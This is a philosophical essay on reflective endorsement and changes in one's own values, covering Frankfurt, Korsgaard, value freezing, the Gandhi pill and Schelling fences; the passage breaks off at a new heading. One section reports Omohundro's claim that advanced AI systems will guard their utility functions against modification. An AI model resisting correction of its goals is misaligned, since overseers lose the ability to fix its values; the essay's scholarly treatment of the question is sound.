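# Reflective endorsement as a standard for changes in one's own values

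## What does it mean to endorse a change in one's own values?

Reflective endorsement is an agent's approval of one of its values, or of a change in its values, after considering it in light of everything else it cares about and knows. The idea belongs to ethics and the theory of rational choice. Philosophers have used it to explain which desires count as a person's own and where reasons for action come from. It also offers a standard for deciding what to do now about values that one expects to change later.

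Most people at some point face a decision that could change what they care about as well as how they live, such as whether to have a child, emigrate or take religious vows. They can often predict this change. They could try to freeze their present values so that no later reflection can alter them, let their values change freely, or allow change on conditions, with some safeguard against ending up with values that they would reject and could no longer leave. Conditional change needs a test for which changes are acceptable, and an obvious candidate is that the agent should endorse the change on reflection. This is really several tests, because an agent whose values change has more than one point of view from which to approve.

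### What counts as a change of values

A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, not merely as a means, and uses to judge how things turn out. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* and *Getting It Right*, observes that vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about health and needed vitamins to stay healthy. In this example, health is the value and vitamins are a means to it. Frankfurt also separates caring from wanting. A man may want to flick a crumb off the table, and be willing to act on the urge, without caring whether the urge goes away. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade.

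A value change is a change in what the agent cares about in this way. Many changes in conduct look like value changes but are not. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values are malleable, imagines a person who likes chocolates and keeps a yellow box at hand because she believes it contains some. When she finds that the box is empty, she loses interest in it, but she likes chocolate as much as before. Only her belief about the box has changed. Similarly, a runner who takes up swimming because of a bad knee has changed only her means if she ran to stay fit. Behaviour can also be forced, as in Ammann's example of somebody acting at gunpoint. A teenager who goes to church every Sunday because his parents insist likewise behaves as a believer would without caring about what believers care about.

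The hardest distinction to draw is between a new value and a new means to an old one. Ammann considers Garry, who sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds. He may now value poetry, or he may have valued pleasure all along and found another source of it. A sceptic can redescribe almost any change in the second way by postulating a deeper value that stayed the same. Ammann replies that if "deeper" only means slower to change, the sceptic has conceded that values change. To deny this, the sceptic needs the much stronger claim that the deep values never change and everything else serves them. Frankfurt's point about caring suggests a way to test Garry. Suppose poetry bores him for a few months. If he only wanted pleasure, he will switch to something else he enjoys, such as cooking, whereas if he values poetry, his boredom will bother him and he will try to regain his interest.

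Ammann sets two conditions for genuine value change. The change has to show in how the person reasons and acts, and it has to have been able, "in the relevant sense", to go another way. Otherwise the person is only unfolding a value that was there from the start. A child who hates all violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace, and the early hatred does not determine which. The second condition depends heavily on what "in the relevant sense" means, since a determinist will say that the child's path was fixed too. Ammann's more general argument is less vulnerable to that objection. Human minds are limited and people keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they cannot have held a stance all along on something they had no way of representing.

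Genuine changes come in three kinds on this account. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. Anna, for example, ate meat, came to think that animals matter morally, and became a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob values courage and comes to value compassion too. In refinement, a person elaborates a value they already have. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks that it also means not misleading people in other ways.

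Real cases are messier than these. Anna counts as an example of replacement only if she already knew the facts about animals. If she had always cared about suffering but had not known that pigs suffer, she corrected a belief. Bob's change looks harmless because he seems to lose nothing, but courage and compassion will eventually conflict, and one will have to give way. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) cites a longer list of changes, drawn up by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher in the 1960s, that includes rescaling some values in relation to others. A person can keep all their values and still become someone their earlier self would find alarming, just by changing how they rank them.

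Some new values displace no earlier ones. Nickel describes a teenager in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to prize open access and playful online company. The context was new, so he had no earlier values about such things, and his earlier self has little to approve or disapprove of. This suggests that the question "would the earlier self endorse this?" will not always have an answer.

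### Stepping back from a desire

Frankfurt starts from a capacity that he thinks is probably unique to humans. A person can observe her own feelings as she has them and approve or disapprove of them. For example, she can want a cigarette and also want not to want one. The second want is a higher-order desire, specifically a second-order desire, because it is about another desire.

Some higher-order desires matter more than others. Frankfurt's 1971 paper, as summarised in Pomona College course notes, describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want it to move him to take the drug. Wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act is a second-order volition, and Frankfurt thinks having such volitions is what makes a creature a person. He also distinguishes three types of addict. The unwilling addict hates the craving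 but gives in to it, the wanton addict takes the drug without any view about which of his desires should move him, and the willing addict is delighted to be an addict.

In his later lectures, Frankfurt argues that a desire alone does not give a person a reason to act. The person has to decide whether to accept the desire as his own and find it a place among his priorities, or to disown it and give it no place. Accepting it does not require enthusiasm, and weary resignation is enough. Where the desire came from makes no difference. Frankfurt rejects Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they partly caused them, and holds that what matters is what a person now does with the desires and traits he has.

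If endorsing a value only requires accepting it wholeheartedly now, endorsement cannot distinguish a conviction produced by careful thought from one produced by years of relentless pressure. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use endorsement to judge changes in values. One response is to consider how the change came about as well as its result, as Ammann does in arguing that some value changes are legitimate and others are not. But then endorsement is no longer the only standard.

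Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, makes the capacity to step back from our impulses central to her account of where obligations come from. When a person steps back from a strong pull to do something, it no longer simply carries her along, and she has to decide whether to treat it as a reason. On Korsgaard's view, for an impulse to be a reason is just for it to survive that scrutiny. Robison-Green (2021), in *Human Identity, Animal Identity, and Reflective Endorsement*, explains that the person decides by consulting her practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". For example, a nurse who feels like gossiping about a patient can ask whether a nurse could do that. Most practical identities can be given up, as when someone stops being a nurse. Korsgaard thinks we cannot give up our identity as human beings, reflective animals who need reasons in order to act,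 and she bases morality on that identity.

When someone's values change, her optional identities change too. A woman who becomes a nun acquires a new description under which to value herself, and impulses that used to fail her scrutiny will start to pass it, even though she is still asking the same question about them.

Robison-Green doubts that introspection deserves this much authority. For example, Mark thinks of himself as a writer, but he hasn't written anything since college. He spends his weekends making furniture, yet it has never occurred to him that he is a woodworker. Janet mistreats her colleagues daily and regards each occasion as an alien impulse that has nothing to do with the loving person she really is. Robison-Green concludes that steady dispositions to behave are a better guide to the self than whatever a person endorses on introspection. This seems right about self-knowledge,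 but it is a weaker objection to endorsement than it first appears. Janet might sincerely approve of kindness and be bad at it, since approving of a standard doesn't require meeting it. The examples do show that a person who says "I have reflected, and these are my values now" can be wrong, so anyone who relies on endorsement as a safeguard should check it against conduct.

A person who reflects thoroughly may reach reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines as the state reached by adjusting one's judgments about cases and one's general principles to one another, in light of relevant arguments and theories, until they agree. In the narrow version she mostly refines the judgments she began with, while in the wide version everything is open to revision and she may end up with an entirely different moral outlook.

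The process may have more than one possible outcome. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a computer model of it and found that simulated agents tend to diverge even when they start with a good deal in common. This is because when a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, the method allows a person to change the principle, ignore the intuition, put the case off until later, or give the principle more slack. The model concerns different agents, so it does not prove that one person could have reached different outcomes, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that for all anyone knows this can happen too.

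### Endorsed by whom, and when?

Frankfurt argues that nobody can work out what to care about from a position of complete neutrality. A person has to know what she already cares about before she can say what she has reason to care about. If so, anyone who endorses a change in her values judges it by some set of values. Because her values are what changed, calling the change "endorsed" is incomplete without saying which set she used.

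Suppose Helen is a reporter in her twenties who prides herself on making up her own mind. A friend belongs to a demanding religious community, and Helen starts to visit at weekends. After a year she moves in, and later she hands over her savings, as all members do. She hesitates for months over a vow of obedience to the community's superior, then takes it against her judgment at the time, largely because she has no money and nowhere else to go. Ten years later she is devout and glad of all of it, though she would have been appalled if somebody had shown her this life before her first visit.

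| Who endorses | What they judge, and by which values | Verdict on Helen's change |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self, in advance | The whole change, by the values she has before the first visit | Rejects it |
| The later self, in retrospect | The whole change, by the values she has ten years on | Approves of it |
| Each self at each step | Only the next step, by the values she has at that moment | Approves of the visits, the move and the gift; rejects the vow |
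| An idealised self | The whole change, by the values she would have with more information, more time to reflect or fewer faults of reasoning | Open until someone says what the idealising includes |

The earlier self and the later self are the same woman at different times, not two people. Frankfurt distinguishes coherence at a time from coherence across time. Helen's desires are in harmony both when she is young and when she is older, so she is coherent at each time. She is not coherent across time, because her younger and older selves could not both agree with the same statement about the community.

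People also face this choice of viewpoint outside philosophy. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to it through a long struggle over whether to adopt a child. He had to choose between deciding by the values he had then and deciding by those he could expect to have as a parent. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that he should treat himself as a kind of collective made up of selves with different values. People who make decisions for someone with dementia face a similar choice. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether carers should go by what the patient used to care about or by how the patient sees things now. People ordinarily ignore former values, such as a man's childhood love of trains, yet many would hesitate to disregard lifelong convictions because an illness has weakened a patient's attachment to them.

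An earlier self can endorse a change in advance even if the new values do not resemble the old ones. A second Helen, for example, might arrive at the community without any faith but hoping to acquire some. She wants to care about prayer, but does not yet. Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, the aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become and tries to find a way to become her. The second Helen's earlier self endorses coming to value prayer, although she can only partly see what is good about it.

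Approval at each step is a less demanding standard than it appears, because approving every step does not mean approving the total change. Agreeing to each drink, for example, does not mean agreeing to get drunk. Suppose the story had no vow and Helen gladly accepted every stage. The earlier Helen would still reject the outcome, which no one ever asked her about. Each time, she approved only the next weekend.

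Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* uses the term "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. The idealised self is supposed to correct for ignorance and confusion on all sides, so it seems to offer a way to settle the disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which changes to Helen would be improvements. Learning more about how such communities treat their members might put her off, while more years of contemplative practice might do the opposite, and it is not obvious that only one of these would make her better informed.

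### Being trapped

Safeguards on value change are supposed to prevent an agent from becoming trapped. An agent is trapped when it holds values that it would reject, either from its earlier standpoint or on reflection, and its state also removes the motive or the means to leave them. Both conditions are necessary. A student who falls in with a cruel set of friends, adopts their contempt for outsiders and drops it a year later had bad values for a year but was not trapped, because the student could still abandon them. Frankfurt points out that people cannot stop loving by an act of will, but most parents who could not stop caring about their children if they tried are not trapped either, because they do not object to caring.

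The two addicts in the notes from Pomona College illustrate two ways a person can get stuck with a change in his values. The unwilling addict wants to be rid of his craving but can't get rid of it. The willing addict doesn't want to be rid of it. He would count as trapped only if he would have rejected addiction beforehand or would reject it on reflection, and then his contentment is part of what traps him. Outsiders will find the unwilling addict much easier to identify because he complains about his craving.

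Helen has lost both her savings and any wish to go. From the standpoint of the reporter she used to be, she is trapped. By the same reasoning, a man who grew up a committed racist and changed completely is also trapped, because his earlier self would have rejected the change and he now cannot imagine wanting to undo it. Hardly anyone will accept that as a reason to have prevented his reform, so rejection by the earlier self cannot be decisive by itself. Like "endorsed", "trapped" is incomplete until one specifies from whose standpoint.

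Both value drift and freezing one's values can leave an agent trapped with values it would reject on reflection. Value drift, meaning change that the agent neither chose nor guided, can do this gradually, with the wish to escape fading along the way. Freezing can do it all at once, without any drift. Suppose Clara had made her values permanent while she still thought that honesty only meant not saying false things. Her earlier self would never object, because those values are still in force. Years later she misleads a friend with a carefully chosen truth, sees the harm, and would on reflection want a wider idea of honesty, but she cannot adopt it.

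## Why would an agent not simply freeze its present values?

Freezing her values at twenty-five would have spared Helen the life in the community that she then found appalling. The general argument for freezing is short:

1. An agent judges possible futures by the values it has now.
2. If its values change, its later self will act on the new values, and so will do less for the present ones.
3. So, by its present values, a future in which they change is worse than one in which they stay the same, other things being equal.
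4. Therefore, if the agent can prevent the change cheaply enough, it should.

"Should" here only means that the agent's present values give it reason to preserve them. The argument doesn't assume that those values are good, or that the agent likes being the way it is. Someone who cares about whales wants there to be whales. If she expects to be indifferent to them in ten years, she expects to stop paying for their protection, which would be bad for whales.

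### Goal preservation and Gandhi's pill

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made this argument about artificial agents in *The basic AI drives*, claiming that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. It then works against everything it used to want. An agent that can foresee this will guard its goals, and will think hard about what they are before it alters itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) later analyzed the question formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

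Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar utility function that refers to its own stored contents, so the agent satisfies it by rewriting them. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save space. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is more interesting because it also applies to people. An agent can sometimes protect what it cares about by coming to value retaliation for its own sake and letting others know. Suppose a shopkeeper becomes vindictive about theft and prosecutes even when it costs her more than the goods were worth. Thieves may avoid her shop, and she may lose less stock than a neighbour who prosecutes only when it is worth the expense.

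The shopkeeper is a counterexample to the second premise, since her changed self does more for her old values. A commenter on the forum LessWrong gives another example, in which Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music there is, while Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about paintings. Both would do well to swap values, because each would then want to do what they are good at.

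A defender of freezing can accept these cases, because the agent's present values support the change in each of them. The argument for freezing then rules out only changes that present values do not support, so it is a version of the view that the earlier self's endorsement is the one that counts.

The comment about Alex and Beth appears under a short post by erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, which sets out the best-known illustration of goal preservation. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him and leave his other values alone. He refuses, because he doesn't want his later self to do things that he now finds abhorrent. Most people think he is right. The case is also unusually easy. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, it works without giving him any reasons, and his present values leave no doubt about the result. (A series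 of weak pills, each of which changes him only slightly, is a harder problem and concerns where to draw a line.)

erratio pairs Gandhi with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is terrible and will not improve. Charlie refuses a permanent cure with no side effects, because he doesn't want his later self to have the delusion that everything is fine. His reasoning has the same form as Gandhi's, but few people would want him to act on it.

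Charlie's case may differ from Gandhi's. Charlie is probably mistaken about his prospects, and correcting a belief is not a value change. Another commenter suggests that he may also care about other things, such as a family who suffer from his depression. But if Charlie had his facts straight and cared about nothing else, he would have the same argument for keeping his despair as Gandhi has for keeping his pacifism.

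Gandhi and Charlie are both what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls reflectively stable. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to modify itself or build a successor, it will only choose designs that think the same way in that respect. In *Reflective stability*, he gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips and so only builds other agents that care only about paperclips, and he warns against confusing stability with being good. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky 2016) describes the general situation, in which agents of two different kinds each want to stay the kind they are. If both want this, the wish is no evidence about which of them has the better values.

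### Wanting to be corrected

Suppose a judge cares about being fair and suspects that she is sometimes unfair in ways she can't see. Her present values include a wish for somebody to correct her. If she evaluates possible futures by those values, she has a reason not to freeze them, because she will prefer a future in which she has improved to one in which she has stayed the same.

The defender's best reply is that the agent should freeze only her wish to be corrected and let that wish guide changes to her other values. She can then preserve a goal and still grow. Gandhi could likewise be open to correction and still refuse the pill, since he has no reason to think it would correct anything.

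But the reply leaves the things the agent cares about, such as whales or peace, open to revision, when the argument was supposed to protect them. The agent also has to specify who or what should correct it. Suppose a man of twenty wants the elders of his church to correct him, and makes that wish permanent. At forty he sees the elders cover up a crime and would on reflection want to stop deferring to them, but he can't. He could have frozen a vaguer wish, to be corrected by whoever really knows better. But then he would use his later values to decide who that is, so the frozen wish would hardly constrain them. He might find a wording between these two, but he would have to choose it at twenty.

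### Situations nobody has met yet

An agent's present values may not settle what to do in situations it has never considered. Suppose a woman who prides herself on loyalty to her family learns from a DNA test that she has a half-brother. They have never met, and he is in debt. Her present values may not settle whether loyalty requires her to help him.

A defender of freezing can reply that new facts change only what a person values as a means. On this view, facts alone cannot settle what to care about for its own sake, so a rational agent that learns something will revise its plans but keep its ultimate values. If Anna gave up meat only because she learned that pigs suffer, freezing her ultimate values would not have stopped her. Much of what people call moral progress may be like this, and to that extent freezing does less harm than its critics suppose.

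The woman with the half-brother, by contrast, could learn everything about him and still not know whether her loyalty should extend to him. She grew up with the people she was related to, so her idea of loyalty developed without her having to decide whether kinship or a shared upbringing mattered. Now she has to decide, and whichever answer she gives will add content to her value, or in Ammann's terms, refine it. Nothing in her past supports the claim that she implicitly valued one or the other all along. The defender could still insist that she did, but Ammann objected to that move earlier.

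The more modest proposal to freeze only settled values is hard to carry out, because people can't reliably tell which of their values are settled. Before the test, this woman would have called family loyalty her most settled value. Her answer may also unsettle other things. If she decides that blood is what counts, she has to rethink her loyalty to her adopted sister.

### Errors, accidents and the twelve-year-old

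Most people can see that their values depend partly on luck. The same person, raised a few hundred miles away or by stricter parents, might care about quite different things. Many can also point to values they once held only because of a mistake. Given this history, it seems rash to make one's present values permanent.

A defender of freezing has two good replies. One is that the origins of an agent's values don't matter, as Frankfurt holds, and that any replacement values would have their own accidental history. The other is that an agent that can identify a mistake in its values should correct it first and then freeze them.

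The second reply assumes that the agent can find all its mistakes now. A person can have good reason to think that some of her values are mistaken, in the sense that she would drop them on reflection, without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone who has written a long reference book believes each sentence in it but expects the book to contain errors, so she would be foolish to sign a contract forbidding a second edition. She would be equally foolish to let strangers rewrite pages at random, because most random changes to a fairly accurate book make it worse. Fallibility is therefore a reason to permit changes through a process that finds more errors than it introduces, but not a reason to welcome value drift.

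The argument for freezing one's values applies to children too, since none of its premises depends on age. A twelve-year-old also judges futures by her present values, and she can be fairly sure that she will do less for them as an adult. If she thinks her pony matters more than anything else and finds romance disgusting, then by her own values she should prevent herself from becoming someone who sells the pony and gets married. This conclusion is awkward, because hardly any adult wishes she had been able to freeze her values at that age.

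One reply is that children are a special case, because a twelve-year-old, unlike an adult, knows little, reasons badly and is still growing up. This is sensible, but it adds the premise that the agent's present values are mature enough to keep. A twenty-year-old also has to consider that at forty she may see her present self much as she now sees herself at twelve.

A tougher defender of freezing one's values would say that the twelve-year-old was right, by her own values, to try to freeze them, and that the adult is right, by hers, to be glad the child failed. These judgments do not contradict each other because they rest on different values. This seems to be the more consistent reply. The adult cannot refute it by saying she is happy with her values now, because she would probably be happy with whatever values she had grown into. But a defender who replies this way can no longer suggest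 that the adult's values deserve to be permanent more than the child's did. Anyone who wants to show that needs to claim that the adult's values, unlike the child's, have finished developing.

### How well people foresee changes in their values

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a survey of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. At every age analysed, people remembered changing more over the past decade than people ten years younger expected to change over the next one. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson called this the "end of history illusion" because people seem to think they have already become who they will remain.

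To study values, the researchers asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten basic values such as hedonism, success and security. Some also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later. The researchers then compared, for instance, the change thirty-year-olds predicted with the change forty-year-olds remembered. The regression coefficient for the difference was −0.46, where a negative number means people predicted less change than others recalled. It was −0.14 for personality and −0.19 for preferences such as favourite food. Older people reported and predicted less change in their values. The gap between prediction and memory was also smaller among them, but the coefficient was still −0.34 for people aged fifty and over.

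Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes. People think well of their own values and may be reluctant to imagine losing them, and they may also assume a change is unlikely because it is hard to imagine. If either is right, feeling that one's values are settled is poor evidence that they won't change.

The method has serious weaknesses, however. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so the people looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. The researchers did compare their personality results with a separate survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the actual figure was 0.52, the remembered figure 0.51 and the predicted figure 0.65. This suggests that people remembered change accurately but predicted too little of it, though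 the researchers made no such check for values.

Jarrett also notes that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose a woman's rating for the importance of security is as likely to rise by two points over the next decade as to fall by two. If she has to name one number, her best guess is her present rating, which the researchers would count as predicting no change. Ten years later she will truthfully report a change of two points, though she was under no illusion at either time. To get around this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and the gap remained. They didn't ask the same question about values, so the effect for values, which was the largest of the three, has the weakest support.

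Later work that did follow people over time has produced mixed results. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of an American survey, roughly nine years apart, with 2,390 participants. About 38 percent correctly predicted how much their life satisfaction would change, 26 percent expected too much change and 36 percent too little. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in their reply, *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, and Busseri and Harris (2020) responded by restating their original conclusion. The dispute has limited bearing on freezing, because someone can become much less satisfied with her life after losing her job while caring about exactly what she cared about before.

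*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) did measure values repeatedly, following 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating seniors for four months. The students rated their values and personality and predicted their later ratings. At the end they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. The seniors also took a general knowledge quiz. Averaged over all the measures, predicted change fell short of actual change by 0.72 standard deviations, and remembered change fell short by 0.51. The result for remembered change is the reverse of Jarrett's worry that people looking back exaggerate how much they have changed.

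Some of this shortfall may be noise. A person's rating can go from six to seven because she is in a different mood, and that adds to her measured change but not to the change she predicts or remembers. The one measure that did not fit the general pattern, a ten-item personality questionnaire, was also much steadier than the shorter personality measure. Answers given two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.92 on the ten-item questionnaire and 0.80 on the shorter one. Noise may also account for some of the measured change in values. And the participants were about twenty-two, so the results are weak evidence about whether a fifty-year-old will keep changing.

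Even allowing for these problems, the evidence weakens the claim that one's present values are the final ones, but the stronger defence of freezing them doesn't rely on that claim. If people's values change more than they expect, someone who wants to protect her present values has a stronger motive to freeze them.

These figures don't measure whether the changes were good. Molouki and colleagues do classify changes as improvements or declines, and they found that participants whose ratings fell had mispredicted more badly than those whose ratings rose. But they defined improvement by asking a hundred other people which changes would please them. These people welcomed an increase in nine of the ten values, all except conformity, so a student who came to care more about power counted as having improved. In the second panel, the researchers also asked the participants themselves, after all the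 other questions, and found the same overall pattern. But a student whose values have changed may be judging the change by her new values.

A common measure of stability is the retest correlation between people's scores at one time and their scores later. It mainly shows whether people keep their relative positions. If everyone in a town came to care two points less about tradition, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone had changed. Measures of absolute change would register the shift, but they would give a racist who became tolerant the same score as a tolerant man who became racist, if both moved the same distance. High stability is no more reassuring, since a psychologist who tested Helen every year after she became devout might find her values remarkably stable.

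## What safeguards constrain change without forbidding it?

An agent who wants her values to be able to change without drifting can set up contingency safeguards. These are arrangements, made in advance, to block, slow, review or reverse a change if a stated condition arises. Some rely on precommitment, in which she makes a future choice harder or impossible for her later self. Others only make her stop and think. Gandhi needed neither kind when somebody offered him the murder pill, because he could see at once that it was a bad idea, but a weaker pill is more dangerous.

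### A million dollars a pill

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a post on LessWrong, imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. A Gandhi with 99 percent of his pacifism would probably behave like the original, and he could save lives by donating the money, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. Perhaps the original Gandhi, on sober reflection, would take five pills and no more. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 percent of the original's pacifism, and another five pills don't seem so bad to him. If each successive Gandhi feels this way, he will end up killing people.

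Some arithmetic shows how this happens. The formula is only an illustration and doesn't come from Alexander. Let the value to Gandhi of taking k pills, in millions of dollars, be

k − w × k² / 10

The first term is the money. The second is the harm Gandhi sees in becoming more willing to kill, and w is how much he cares about that harm. w starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 with each pill. For the original Gandhi, the fifth pill adds $100,000 of value and a sixth would subtract $100,000, so he stops at five. By his original values, five pills are worth $2.5 million and ten would be worth nothing.

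After five pills, w is 0.95. Suppose Gandhi now measures harm relative to the man he has become. Five more pills are then worth 5 − 0.95 × 25/10, or about $2.6 million, so he takes them. He takes the pills in the next rounds for the same reason.

| Pills already taken | w | Further pills he wants | Their value to him | Value of the new total to the original Gandhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
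| 5 | 0.95 | 5 | $2.6 million | $0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 6 | $2.8 million | −$9.6 million |
| 16 | 0.84 | 6 | $3.0 million | −$26.4 million |

Each successive Gandhi thinks he is getting a good bargain, but in the twelfth round he takes the last of a hundred pills, which the original Gandhi would count as a loss of $900 million.

The fall in w contributes surprisingly little to the start of the slide. If Gandhi at 95 percent still measured harm from where he began, he would refuse the sixth pill, because he would value the harm at $1.045 million and receive only $1 million. He takes it because he treats his present self as the new starting point. Requiring him to read a letter from the original Gandhi before each pill might therefore stop him. But the letter would work only while he still thought the original was the right person to measure himself against, and Alexander's 95 percent Gandhi already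 regards the original as a "stuck-up goody-goody".

Alexander's own solution is for Gandhi to pick a number of pills that stands out as a dividing line, such as five, and commit himself to stopping there. He can swear an oath, or leave his most treasured possessions with a friend who has instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. With the numbers above, the threat deters the later Gandhi only if he values those possessions at more than about $2.6 million, which is what he would gain from one more round.

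### Seeing the whole slope at once

Each of these Gandhis looks only one round ahead. He would still need a boundary even if he treated the first pill as a decision about the entire slope. If he thought that one pill would lead to a hundred, he would refuse it and give up a bargain that was worth $2.5 million to him.

He can do better if the later Gandhis also see what is coming. Suppose they decide on one pill at a time and none of them can bind his successors. A Gandhi who has taken 69 pills or more cares so little about pacifism that he is happy to go on to a hundred. The Gandhi who has taken 68 is not, and he stops because he knows that one more pill would lead to all the rest. The same reasoning, applied backwards, gives earlier stopping points at 48, 33, 20 and 9. The original Gandhi can therefore expect to end up at nine pills, which is worth $0.9 million to him. The exact number depends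 on the formula, but foresight will generally stop the later Gandhis at a different point from the one the original would choose. Here, a boundary at five pills would be worth $1.6 million more to him than ending up at nine.

Foresight also slightly reduces the stake needed to enforce the boundary, because a 95 percent Gandhi who expects to stop at nine pills gains about $2.5 million by crossing the line at five. But Alexander notes that the 95 percent Gandhi is eager to set his own boundary at 90 percent. If he can hold his successor to it, he no longer has to fear sliding further, and the original Gandhi again needs the full $2.6 million stake.

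The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a similar puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each move seems worth making, yet the high settings are excruciating. Unlike Gandhi's, this man's preferences never change, and he hates being at setting 1,000.

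That difference affects which remedies work. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that a rational person will generally stick to a plan if they would later regret abandoning it. This is good advice for the man with the device, but the Gandhi at the bottom of the slope has no regrets. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that a person even needs a plan. In their example, someone surfing the web instead of writing an important memo can stop whenever she likes, as long as she leaves enough time to write it. But she still wants to finish the memo. Gandhi's idea of stopping "in good time" changes as his values change, so a line he drew beforehand is more useful to him.

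Looking ahead to where a series of small steps leads can also work together with setting a fixed limit. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night when he has work in the morning. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem harmless, so he tells himself that he will either stop then or probably play until dawn, because no later time would work as well as a limit. He needs midnight as a boundary for this reasoning to convince him.

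### A boundary with a stake

A boundary works best if anybody can tell when the agent has crossed it. Gandhi's sixth pill is a clear trigger, whereas "becoming too violent" would leave him room to argue. In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1984) recommends bright lines and no exceptions for the same reason. Gandhi can do as he likes up to the line, and if the stake is large enough, his later self will stop there without anyone restraining him.

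The stake has to be something the later self will still value. Schelling suggests that a smoker agree to pay $100 for every cigarette he smokes without a day's notice, with the money going to a political candidate he despises. This may well deter him, because quitting smoking does not alter his politics. A similar penalty would work poorly for a young socialist who fears turning conservative and promises to pay the conservative party if she ever votes for it, because by then she might be glad to donate. Simply losing money is a safer stake, because people with very different values all have a use for money.

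Gandhi also has to guess how strong the temptation will be. If the price doubles to $2 million a pill, the 95 percent Gandhi would gain about $10.5 million from another round, and the risk of losing a $3 million stake will not stop him. He could instead let his friend confiscate whatever the sixth and later pills earn. He would then gain nothing by taking those pills, whatever the price, and would stop as long as he had some reluctance left.

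Another weakness of most boundaries outside the thought experiment is that a person's values can change even while she keeps to the boundary. When Gandhi refuses a pill, he also keeps his pacifism, because the pill would have changed it. But suppose Anna, the vegetarian, agrees to pay her brother $5,000 if she ever eats meat again. Ten years later she has stopped caring about animals, but she still eats lentils because she can't spare the money. A commenter on *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, a later LessWrong post, objects that a boundary enforces the conduct that a person's present values support and hurts her if her values change, without preventing the change. Another replies that people strengthen a value by acting on it and weaken it by making exceptions.

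Both are probably right about some people. Anna might have stayed attached to animals because she kept cooking for herself and meeting other vegetarians, or she might have come to resent being vegetarian. How much the objection matters depends on what she wanted to protect. Sticking to the diet grudgingly still serves her aim if she wanted fewer animals to suffer, but not if she wanted to remain someone who cares about them.

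The line is arbitrary, as Alexander admits, and nothing special happens to Gandhi at the fifth pill. This is no great problem while he remembers why he drew the line, but people can keep following a rule after the reasons for it are gone. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* recommends firm lines for things whose benefits are slow and hard to see, such as being home for family dinners, and advises against them where circumstances change quickly. The discussion there also includes the maxim that one should change a rule and follow the new one, never simply break the old one. This is sensible for most purposes but dangerous for Gandhi, because at 95 percent he will happily change the rule to ten pills and follow it to the letter. He therefore has to settle in advance who can move the line and when.

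One proposal for keeping boundaries flexible enough is to bind only general commitments and leave specific ones open. A woman who gives to charity might bind herself to donate a tenth of her income to whatever helps others most, but not to any particular cause or to a fixed view about how animals compare with people, so that she can redirect the money if she learns something new. This works well if her main worry is that she will become selfish and find excuses for it. But a general commitment is easy to reinterpret, and in twenty years she may sincerely believe that what helps others most is the opera house where her friends sit on the board. A more specific commitment would be harder to explain away but more likely to contain a mistake.

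A boundary also protects bad values as effectively as good ones. One danger of letting people bind themselves, according to Schelling (1982) in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, is that "the wrong self gets the jump". A man who later gave up his racism could have promised at twenty to forfeit his house if he ever married outside his race.

### Someone else who holds the key

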